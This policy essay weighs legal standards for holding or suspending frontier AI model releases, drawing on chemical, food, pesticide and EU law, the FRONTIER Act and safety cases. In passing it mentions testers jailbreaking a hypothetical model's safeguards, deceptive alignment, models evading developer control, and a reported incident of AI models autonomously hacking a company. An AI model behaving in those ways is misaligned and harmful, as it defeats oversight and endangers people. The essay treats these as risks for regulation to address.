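In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants independent evaluators to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?" before any frontier model launches. A model that failed would stay off the market. Sexton does not specify what happens if the evaluators can't decide, but if release depends on a favourable answer, it would presumably have to wait.

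Sexton would soften the rule in two ways. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a new model before the public, and any decision to block or release a model would be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. The evaluator could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, or licensed private auditors. Either way, he wants Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

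He cites the June suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 to argue for a statutory process. By his account, another company found a jailbreak and told officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations, and the directive followed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but met a very different response. A mandatory review would at least put both models through the same tests. His appeal to precedent is weaker, because the memo lists cars among the products the United States vets before they reach the public, when American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts afterwards through recalls.

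Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have also asked for mandatory testing, but they differ on what should happen to a model that does badly. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. OpenAI's blueprint, published the same month, would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan points out that this requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff to keep up with evaluations. Under a rule that holds the model until the evaluation is complete, the same staff shortage would delay the release.

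OpenAI has since moved some way toward the stricter view. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that the law should require developers to monitor for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues an objective against human intent, and to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". He did not ask for a government veto over releases.

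### How chemical law made the change

Congress has already changed the law for the chemical industry so that a company must wait if the regulator has not responded, when before it could go ahead. Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2016), requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical.

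For the Act's first forty years, the company could start production when the period ran out, unless the agency had acted. The law did not require the company to test the chemical first, and few did so voluntarily. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data.

The EPA could act when information was missing, but with difficulty. According to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Manufacturing and processing notices*, it had to find that it lacked the information for a reasoned evaluation, and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or would reach people or the environment in substantial amounts. It could then propose an order. If the company filed specific objections within 30 days, the order did not take effect, and the agency had to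 ask a court for an injunction.

In June 2016 Congress changed "and" to "or" between those two findings, so a lack of information became sufficient on its own. It also replaced "may issue a proposed order" with "shall issue an order" and removed the company's power to stop an order by objecting. The EPA must now reach one of several findings on every new chemical, and companies cannot begin manufacture until it does. The table omits a separate ground for chemicals that companies will make in large quantities.

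| The EPA's finding | How much the agency must know | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Enough to reach a favourable conclusion | The company may start |
| Insufficient information | Only that it cannot make a reasoned evaluation | An order limiting or prohibiting manufacture, as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk |
| "May present" an unreasonable risk | Enough to suspect a risk, though information is lacking | The same kind of order |
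| "Presents" an unreasonable risk | Enough to conclude that the risk exists | A rule or order limiting or prohibiting manufacture |

"May present" is a low standard. In 1988, a federal appeals court interpreted the same words in another part of the Act and held that the EPA needs a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting a risk, but need not show that the risk is more likely than not. For "presents", the agency has to conclude that the chemical is in fact an unreasonable risk. The EPA may prohibit manufacture under any of the three findings, so the weaker ones can lead to an order as severe as the strongest. However, an order may go no further than is necessary for protection.

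The 2016 law also requires the EPA to judge these risks "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". A regulator under that rule could not weigh Model M's commercial value against its dangers. It might still count the attacks that security engineers would prevent with the model, since those bear on risk, but lawyers would dispute that.

The EPA may extend the 90-day review for good cause, by no more than another 90 days in total. It must publish its reasons, and the company can challenge them in court. But the company can no longer go ahead just because the extension has run out. If the EPA still hasn't decided by then, the review continues, and the agency must refund the company's fee unless the company caused the delay.

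Reviews slowed sharply. By early 2017 more than 600 chemicals were awaiting a decision, about twice the usual number. The EPA announced that August that it had cleared the backlog, but the GAO found in 2023 that the agency typically completed fewer than one in ten new-chemical reviews within 90 days. In May 2025 the EPA counted more than 500 new chemicals past their legal deadline. Congress has not eased the rule. Counsel Stack's edition of the statute, which runs into 2026, lists no amendment to section 5 after 2016.

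These delays are the best evidence against a hold that lasts until someone resolves the findings. The change in the law contributed to them, but the GAO also blamed poor workforce planning. The EPA handles hundreds of notices a year, whereas Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. A well-funded office overseeing so few developers might keep up. If it didn't, delays would hurt AI developers more than chemical companies, whose products may still sell for decades after a year's delay.

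### Safety cases

A developer that must resolve test findings needs to know what counts as resolving them. One option is to require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British law has required one for every offshore oil and gas platform since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case and may not run the platform until the regulator accepts it.

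A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that someone can check. Model M's developer might start by claiming that selling access through its own servers gives an untrained person no materially better chance of making a biological weapon. It could argue that the model doesn't know enough to help, but the laboratory trial weakens that argument because more people finished the task with the model than without it. Or it could argue that its safeguards stop anyone who asks for such help. The testers' few successful jailbreaks matter here because a patient attacker can keep trying. The developer might answer that it will close an account after a few suspicious requests, and the regulator could test that.

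The claim covers only access through the developer's servers. It would no longer hold if the developer published the weights, because users could then remove the safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly treats frontier AI as safety-critical in some deployment contexts, where a failure could kill people or cause significant property damage. It works through a basic case for two hazards: a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others.

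OpenAI began adopting safety cases in the autumn of 2026, starting with training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

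A hold statute could borrow a procedure from OpenAI's training safety guidelines, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. A colleague from outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The company is also to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem might invalidate the case. In a release hold, government testers could write the dissent, and any point the developer had not answered would count as an unresolved finding.

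In November OpenAI extended the approach from training to release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* covers safety cases and a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company had delayed some releases, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because the models did not yet meet its safety standards. OpenAI acknowledged that stronger evidence requirements slow releases. In its *Preparedness Framework*, it had already promised not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, which is close to the test in S.5616.

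This makes it harder for developers to argue that no company could work under such a rule. But OpenAI decides for itself whether its models meet its standards, and it can change those standards. A law would give that decision to someone who gains nothing from the release.

A safety case can also fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. They had also handed it over with about 40 per cent of the hazards still marked "open". Supporters of a strict hold can cite this as a strong example of why an open item should stop the process. Sceptics can reply that the aircraft had a safety case, and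 the officials responsible accepted it despite its flaws.

### Can any model pass?

Critics object that nobody can show a frontier model to be safe. People can ask it anything, so testers can't try every request, and even after a clean set of results there is some chance that the next test would have found a problem. Some finding will therefore always be open. A rule that literally required the developer to resolve every finding would ban new models. More likely, officials would decide which open findings to overlook, which would recreate the unpredictability that senators complained about in June.

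Sexton concedes that deeming a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". But the laws that this view draws on do not require proof of safety. The EPA clears a chemical that is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. An offshore operator must reduce its risks to as low as reasonably practicable.

Airlines deal with unresolved faults every day, and they don't have to ground a plane over a broken reading light. Regulators approve a minimum equipment list for each type of aircraft, which sets out what may be out of order, under what conditions, and for how long. Some faults must be fixed within three days, others within ten or 120. If a fault affects safety and isn't on the list, the plane stays on the ground. A hold statute could similarly list the test findings that may remain open when a model is released, set conditions and deadlines for resolving them, and keep the hold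 in place for any unlisted finding that affects safety.

One is a materiality test, under which only a finding that could change the decision keeps a model off the market. The regulator would ask what the worst plausible result is and whether it would justify a restriction. If Model M's unfinished cyber test could at worst show that it matches models already on sale, the result might not matter. Whether it does depends on the baseline. The baseline in S.5616 was having no frontier model at all, so even a model no more dangerous than its released rivals would have shown an increase in risk. A materiality test also leaves room for judgement, and testers who don't know how serious a finding is may not know whether it is material.

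Congress could also make the agency publish a closed list of required tests before the hold begins. The developer would know what it had to pass, and officials could not add a new test on day 29. S.5616 came close to this, with a single evaluation, published rubrics and a ban on requiring the evaluation to cover anything beyond its five kinds of risk. But a fixed list goes out of date, and developers can train models to do well on it. It also omits dangers that nobody can measure yet. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control over AI systems or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. Congress could let the agency add tests between models but not during a hold, except to follow up a specific danger that a listed test has revealed.

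The agency can also impose conditions instead of refusing. Since 2016 a chemical company under an EPA order may start production "while any required information is being developed", provided it complies with the order, which may limit the quantity or require protective equipment. For a model, the order could work like the FDA's partial holds and allow access for vetted customers only. This is the most useful of the devices because it makes waiting less burdensome, and an agency that can grant partial access has less reason to fully approve a doubtful model. Partial access works only for uses that the developer can later stop.

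Under these limits, a model would stay off the market only if a listed test produced a material finding that no condition could contain. This answers the objection that no model could ever pass. It also considerably narrows the case for a hold, and opponents of a strict hold might accept much of it.

### What this view decides for Model M

On day 27 Model M has three open findings. The laboratory result and the jailbreaks should be considered together, because anyone who gets past the safeguards can use whatever skill the model has. The developer could try to show that the people who used Model M learned nothing beyond what an ordinary textbook teaches, or it could repair the safeguard and invite the testers to try again. Until it does one or the other, this view bars a general release, even after day 30.

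The form of the order depends on which law Congress copies. Under the test in S.5616, the government could prohibit deployment if it judged the biological risk insufficiently mitigated, and the developer would fix the model and submit it for a second review. Chemical law would allow an order that let vetted customers use the model on the developer's servers during the repairs. Sexton's plan would give defenders of critical infrastructure access first and set an end date for the decision.

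Holding the model because of the unfinished cyber test is harder to justify, because only the government's testers can supply the answer. Chemical law still makes the company wait in that situation, but refunds its fee. A hold statute that followed the argument more closely would give the testers a deadline for the cyber test, after which they could rely only on the results they had.

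## The case for a low threshold at first and a higher one later

A strict hold may have no natural end. If the developer can't resolve a finding, or the testers can't finish their work, the model may stay off the market because of a months-old suspicion. A rising standard would prevent this. Officials could extend a hold at first on reasonable grounds to suspect a danger, but a longer hold would require a firm finding that the danger exists.

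Criminal law works similarly. Police may arrest a suspect on probable cause and hold him briefly, but the state can imprison him for years only if it proves his guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If he is acquitted, the arrest is still lawful.

For AI models, the argument rests partly on how long it takes to collect evidence. Testers who have had a model for four weeks can report that it helped some people through a laboratory task. They may need a larger trial, different tasks and advice from specialists to find out whether the same help would matter for a real weapon. If the law required firm proof on day 30, it would let through the models whose dangers take longest to establish. By day 100, lack of time is a weaker excuse for not having that proof. If testers have searched thoroughly for a danger and still can't show it, the danger is somewhat less likely to exist, provided that their tests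 could have found it.

The argument also depends on a short delay doing little harm. A developer that releases a model a month late loses a month of sales and some ground to its rivals, but it can't take back the weights of a dangerous model once it has published them. The losses grow as a hold continues, though, and a model that competitors have overtaken may be worth little when the hold ends. Officials should therefore need better evidence for a longer order.

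A rising standard gives officials a reason to work quickly, since an agency that learns nothing during an extension loses its power to hold the model. It also gives the developer a reason to stall if the missing evidence is in its own files. The statute would need to make the developer hand over what the testers ask for, and pause the extension's time limit while the developer refuses.

Congress could make the later stage more demanding by raising the threshold, for instance from a significant risk of serious harm to a probable catastrophe. Or it could keep one threshold throughout and require officials to be more certain that the model meets it. Chemical law mainly takes the second approach, distinguishing a substance that "may present" an unreasonable risk from one that "presents" it. The most detailed American proposal for AI also keeps one threshold throughout.

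### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

That proposal is in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, one of the cosponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a committee session to amend and vote on the bill, and he hoped to add language on containing AI models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

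Most of the bill concerns transparency, audits and incident reports. Section 8, as introduced, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders that suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The ground for every such order is an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size and kind. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve the model doing one of the following:

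- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information doesn't count if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore probably couldn't defend its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers.

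The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" but does not say how soon a risk must arise to be impending. Section 8 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Commerce Department could raise that figure by regulation but could not lower it, so the section would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer operations.

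A final order is valid only if the Secretary issues it while a provisional order on substantially the same activity is in force.

| | Provisional order | Final order | Renewal of a final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A new written finding on the facts at the time of renewal |
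| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days | 90 days each time, with no limit on the number of renewals |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions allowed | Required, with redactions allowed |

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and to fix the problem. The Secretary may skip this step if the danger is too imminent, but must explain why in writing and, promptly after issuing the order, offer the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It must describe the source of the danger "with reasonable particularity" and state the conditions for lifting the order. If a repair would remove the danger, the order must describe the repair.

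An order can be narrow. The Secretary could bar a developer from publishing a model's weights but let it sell access through its own servers, or restrict sales only until a particular safeguard is in place. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model, including renamed fine-tuned copies, and later models that the developer trains in substantial part on its outputs. A violation can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who violates an order willfully risks up to ten years in prison.

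The developer has ten days to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision, even if the developer loses, unless a final order has replaced it. A developer that requests a hearing on the first day therefore cuts the order's maximum length from 45 days to about 37. If the Secretary hasn't decided by day 45, the order lapses and no final order can follow. Under the drug rules, by contrast, a trial stays on hold when the FDA is late in answering a sponsor.

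The Secretary can't restart the time limit by issuing another provisional order on the same activity unless the facts are "materially different." This is the main rule keeping the early stage short. To issue a final order, the Secretary must set out its factual basis and main reasons in writing. If the department has published relevant test methods, officials must first apply them to the case and attach the result.

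Either kind of order must end early, in whole or in part, once the developer meets the stated conditions or lifting the order would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted or narrowed, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days, but the Secretary may summarily reject a repeat application that offers nothing substantially new.

### What section 8 leaves undefined

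At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the provisional order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. This puts the burden of proof on the government, but the bill does not define "adequate evidence."

Federal procurement rules use the same phrase. An agency can suspend a contractor from new government work on adequate evidence of misconduct, which the rules define as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief. A federal appeals court compared this standard to probable cause in *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972). To debar the contractor, typically for up to three years, the agency generally needs a preponderance of the evidence or a conviction. A suspension must normally end within 12 months, or 18 if the Justice Department asks for more time, unless legal proceedings have begun. Procurement law thus has the structure this view recommends for AI, with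 a stated standard of proof at each stage.

If Congress borrowed the procurement definition, a Secretary who was 40 per cent sure that a model met the threshold might win the hearing. A developer would argue instead for "more likely than not", the usual standard in formal agency hearings, under which the same Secretary would lose. The drafters could easily have settled this by specifying a standard, as they did elsewhere in the bill for lawsuits against the independent organisations that assess the largest developers, where the plaintiff must prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence".

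The gap is larger at the final stage because the hearing concerns only the provisional order, and the bill gives the developer no separate hearing on the final finding or on any renewal. The bill also does not state how sure the Secretary must be when making the final finding. The developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the judge may set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Vanda lost its challenge to the FDA's drug hold under a similarly deferential form of review. A final order is more formal than a provisional one, with written reasons that the public can read, but the bill does not clearly require better evidence for it. Congress could raise the standard by writing "more likely than not" into the final stage and giving the developer a hearing on that question.

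The bill also treats a model's benefits inconsistently. The independent organisations would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, but Section 8 does not mention benefits. A model with very large benefits could therefore pass the organisations' test and still be open to an emergency order because it carries a "foreseeable and material" risk of disaster. The bill does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material.

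Section 8 would not routinely make developers wait before releasing a model, or require the government to test one. The Secretary would have to learn of a danger in some other way, such as from an incident report, and section 8 includes no power to demand the model or the developer's records. To use these stages for ordinary pre-release reviews, Congress would have to add mandatory testing and a duty to supply evidence.

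It would also have to reconsider the first stage. A threshold of imminent catastrophe may suit an emergency order against a model already in use, but it is very demanding for a 30-day extension that would let testers repeat an experiment. Section 8 lowers the confidence the Secretary needs at first, but not the level of danger required. A routine extension could lower both, for example by requiring reasonable grounds to suspect that release would create a significant risk of serious harm.

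### Detaining suspect food

Food law shows how this might work in a routine setting. Under section 304(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an FDA officer who finds suspect food during an inspection can order its owner not to move it. When Congress created this power in 2002, it required the officer to have "credible evidence or information" that the food presented a threat of serious adverse health consequences or death.

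In 2011 the Food Safety Modernization Act changed the test to "reason to believe" that the food is adulterated or misbranded. This lowered both the standard of proof and the threshold. The officer no longer has to show that anyone might die, since food can be adulterated because it contains filth or misbranded because its label omits an allergen.

Congress kept its 2002 time limit, under which a detention may last for a reasonable period of up to 20 days, or up to 30 if the FDA needs more time to start a court case. To take the food away permanently, the government must file a seizure action and, if the owner contests it, prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the food is adulterated or misbranded. That threshold is the same for detention and at trial, but at trial the government must be more certain that the food meets it, and a judge decides.

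The owner can appeal a detention order to the FDA, which must offer an informal hearing and confirm or end the order within five days. If the agency misses this deadline, the order ends. If it confirms the order, the owner can go to court immediately. Congress also told the FDA to write faster procedures for bringing court cases over perishable food, because even a short detention can destroy the food's value.

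Thirty days is enough to prepare a case about salmonella because a laboratory can often test a food sample within days and the law already defines adulteration. Officials may need longer to establish whether a model's help with a laboratory task would also help someone make a weapon. This favours a longer first period for AI, perhaps closer to the FRONTIER Act's 45 days, during which officials would still have to gather evidence.

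### European law on suspected risks

The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes between evidence that justifies an investigation and evidence that justifies a remedy, although it does not make developers wait for a government test before release. Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientists send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model for systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models, with or without an alert. The office can ask for access to the model, including its source code.

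Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission needs evidence for the concern but does not have to find that harm is likely. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The same article lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", but it sets no separate level of evidence for doing so. The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" appears only in the clause on risk-reduction measures. Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, should still require stronger reasons for a recall than for risk-reduction measures. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make these binding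 instead of ordering other measures.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained its powers under Articles 92 and 93 only on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026 the Commission had held the powers for four months, too short a time to build up a body of decisions on what makes a concern "substantiated". The Act doesn't require the Commission to announce when it opens an evaluation, so outsiders might not learn of the first one immediately.

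An older case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), gives a better idea of the minimum evidence required. In December 1998 the EU's Council of Ministers withdrew its authorisation of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to livestock to make them grow faster, and Pfizer sued. The Council feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had reviewed the evidence, including an experiment on live rats, and had not found an immediate risk to public health.

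The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002. It ruled that authorities cannot base a preventive measure on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". The available scientific data must adequately support the claim that a risk exists, but authorities need not wait for conclusive proof of its reality or extent. Authorities may depart from their expert committee's advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific weight.

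For an AI hold, *Pfizer* supports acting on an incomplete but relevant experiment, but not merely because a model might be dangerous in some way that nobody has tested. The case is a weaker precedent for keeping the first stage short, because the Council's measure provided for a review by the end of 2000, but the EU never restored the authorisation and from 2006 banned antibiotics as growth promoters altogether.

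### The risk of pretext

A low initial standard could make it easy for officials to punish a company they dislike or extract concessions from it. They would need only a worrying test result, and most frontier models will probably produce one. Even a short order can do serious damage, as the Commerce Department's June directive to Anthropic showed.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticised that directive for relying on ad hoc and possibly questionable authority not designed for frontier AI, and for giving the company no due process. He left open whether the decision was wise, since that depended on how serious the vulnerability was, but he thought even a justified decision needed a better legal basis.

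Supporters of a rising standard can reply that the June suspension happened without any published standard, so a low one would have been an improvement. Under section 8, the department would have had to identify the danger and the conditions for ending the order. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and seen the evidence, and four congressional committees would have received a copy of the order within three days.

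This reply is good but incomplete, because section 8 has a serious gap where abuse is most likely. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, the developer never gets to argue in court that the evidence was too weak. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish a provisional order either. A Secretary acting in bad faith could suspend a model for six weeks, offer to lift the order in return for an unrelated concession, and let it expire so that no court could review the evidence.

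Congress could address this problem, as food law suggests, by giving the developer a quick internal appeal and then letting a judge review the provisional order within days. The judge would decide only whether officials had reasonable grounds to suspect the danger. This would keep the initial standard low but require officials to prove they had met it.

Officials might also use a pretext to avoid section 8. The section would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials who gave a different reason might still be able to use export controls. In June the Commerce Department cited an undisclosed national security concern, so a developer in Anthropic's position could have had trouble showing that section 8 applied at all.

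A low standard allows officials to act early, but they may still decline to act when they should. Section 8 provides that the Secretary "may" issue an order, so even overwhelming evidence would not oblige the Secretary to issue one. Bullock observed in July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

### Can an unreleased model pose an imminent risk?

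"Imminent" may be the wrong word for a release hold. A finished model may not be hurting anyone while it sits on its developer's servers. After release, a malicious user might need months to learn how to exploit it and months more to obtain materials for a weapon. A developer could argue that a disaster a year away isn't imminent, and that the government should wait until someone tries to cause one. But if the developer has published the weights by then, the government will have lost its best chance to prevent the disaster.

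Under the FRONTIER Act, an imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" risk, so the adjectives describe the risk and not the disaster. If Model M's developer plans to publish the model's weights in three days, the risk from publication is arguably impending now, even if an attack would take a year. Similarly, a bus with faulty brakes is dangerous from the moment it leaves the depot, whether or not it reaches a steep hill that day.

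This reading makes the power usable before release, but "imminent" would then exclude very little, because almost any catastrophically risky model close to release would qualify. A judge might resist the reading for that reason, especially since courts have often read "imminent" more strictly in other laws.

Another bipartisan bill uses a test that doesn't depend on timing. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models autonomously hacked the AI startup Hugging Face without OpenAI intending it. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is high. Even after an incident this alarming, the Secretary would still need to connect the model's behaviour to a risk of more than 50 casualties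 or $1 billion in damage.

However, capability alone is too broad a test, because many useful models may be capable of contributing to a catastrophe through some improbable chain of events. A better test for a release hold would be the kind and size of the risk the model would create once people could use it. Congress could then reserve "imminent" for orders that take effect before the developer has had a chance to respond. Under the FDA's rules for ending drug trials, for example, the agency must find an "immediate and substantial danger" only when it acts without a prior hearing.

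### Both stages applied to Model M

On day 27 the government has reasonable grounds for a short extension. More people finished the laboratory task with Model M's help than without it, and the testers got past the model's safeguards four times. These specific facts point to a possible danger. The unfinished cyber test has produced no result, so an order based on it alone would rest on the kind of hypothetical risk that the court rejected in *Pfizer*. The testers can still complete it during an extension justified on other grounds.

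Section 8 as drafted would be harder to use because, even for a provisional order, the Secretary would have to determine from 60 people's attempts at a harmless task that release presents a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Specialists would need to explain why success at that task suggests that the AI could help with a real weapon. Without that explanation, the developer would have a strong argument at the hearing that the evidence was inadequate.

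Suppose the specialists supply the link and the Secretary issues a provisional order on day 27. The order bars the developer from publishing the weights or selling the model to the general public, but allows vetted customers to use it on the developer's servers. The order can last until day 72. During that time, the testers run a larger trial while the developer repairs the safeguards.

If the larger trial confirms that Model M gives dangerous help, and attackers can still get past the repaired safeguards, the Secretary can make a written finding and extend the restrictions to day 162 at the latest. If the trial shows no such help, or the repair stops every attack the testers can devise, the restrictions should end.

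The testers might instead return on day 72 with only the original results. The Secretary would then have no better evidence than on day 27, and that evidence would not support a final order if the standard had actually risen. The developer could release Model M to everyone, including its weights, without having resolved the findings.

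## The case for requiring likely or imminent severe harm

A rising standard would let officials keep Model M from the public for six weeks because of a suspicion. Some people think even that is too much power, and would let the government block a finished model only if severe harm is likely, or so imminent that slower measures would come too late. A weaker finding might justify more tests or a public warning, but the developer could release the model in the meantime.

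They worry mainly that officials will use the power for political ends. They can point to the Pentagon, which designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic sued. It argued that business partners were rethinking their contracts and federal agencies were removing Claude, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Federal judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order protecting Anthropic while the lawsuit continued. The law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that a court had struck down the blacklisting by early September.

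The designation threatened Anthropic's business with the government and its contractors. Castro argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the same officials could have threatened all of the company's revenue if they had been able to hold up a model. Castro wrote the paper for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes any requirement for government approval before release.

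Delaying a model's release can also harm people, though they are hard to identify. Suppose a water company's engineers would have used Model M to find a flaw in their control system, and criminals exploit that flaw during the hold. The households that lose their water will not connect the loss with a decision about an AI model. If Model M is instead released and helps the criminals, a congressional committee will ask who approved its release. Officials who fear that committee will tend to hold too many models for too long, and a demanding threshold helps counteract that tendency.

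Many supporters would also have a judge make the decision. The president can't fire a federal judge over her rulings. She normally hears both sides and gives reasons, and she can't offer to lift an order in return for an unrelated favour. An agency that has to persuade her will probably check its evidence more carefully before it acts. Lin's injunction shows that a court can restrain officials, but it came after the Pentagon had made its designation, so it supports fast judicial review of an agency's order at least as well as it supports making the agency go to court first.

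### Giving the government no power to block

Castro was responding to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, who had said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then said the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers. Castro sees the tension between these two statements as the basic problem with a permission system, in which technical decisions inevitably become political.

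He also thinks federal reviews are too slow. Developers often produce new models within months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. Foreign developers would keep releasing models during an American review, and anyone could download the open ones. Attackers already exploit insecure code without advanced AI, so he would rather repair the code than suppress the models. He raises a free-speech objection too, comparing models to publications. He wants Congress to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, more money to evaluate models in partnership with their developers.

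The aircraft comparison shows how slow a review can become, but a 30-day hold with a fixed end has little in common with certifying an airliner. The point about foreign models is stronger, especially against a long prohibition. Even so, if an equally capable foreign model appears six months later, banks and hospitals will have had six months to repair their systems, which helps only if they use the time. Castro's preference for repairs also works better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A software company can patch a flaw in days, but nobody can protect a whole population from a new pathogen that quickly.

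Voluntary testing leaves open what happens if CAISI finds an immediate danger and the developer decides to release the model anyway. Castro acknowledges that the more important question is what follows once the government has access, and he worries that officials will impose limits through their contracts with AI companies. Officials who are alarmed enough will use whatever power they can find, as the Commerce Department did in June with export controls, which weren't designed for the purpose. The Cato Institute complained that the administration had effectively forced major models to shut down without any public explanation. Even if Congress refuses to create a blocking power, officials may still block a model. This is the best reason for opponents of such a power to accept a narrow one.

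### Imminent hazard in pesticide law

The EPA permanently removes a pesticide from the market by cancelling its registration, but the manufacturer can demand a hearing that may take years. For decades, section 6(c) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act has allowed the EPA to suspend the registration in the meantime, though only when necessary to prevent an "imminent hazard".

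Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, a pesticide poses an "imminent hazard" when its continued use during the cancellation proceeding "would be likely to result in unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The environment includes people here, and the EPA decides what is unreasonable by comparing the pesticide's risks with its economic and social benefits. A pesticide that saves a harvest may therefore stay in use despite a risk that would be unacceptable in one that only improves the look of lawns.

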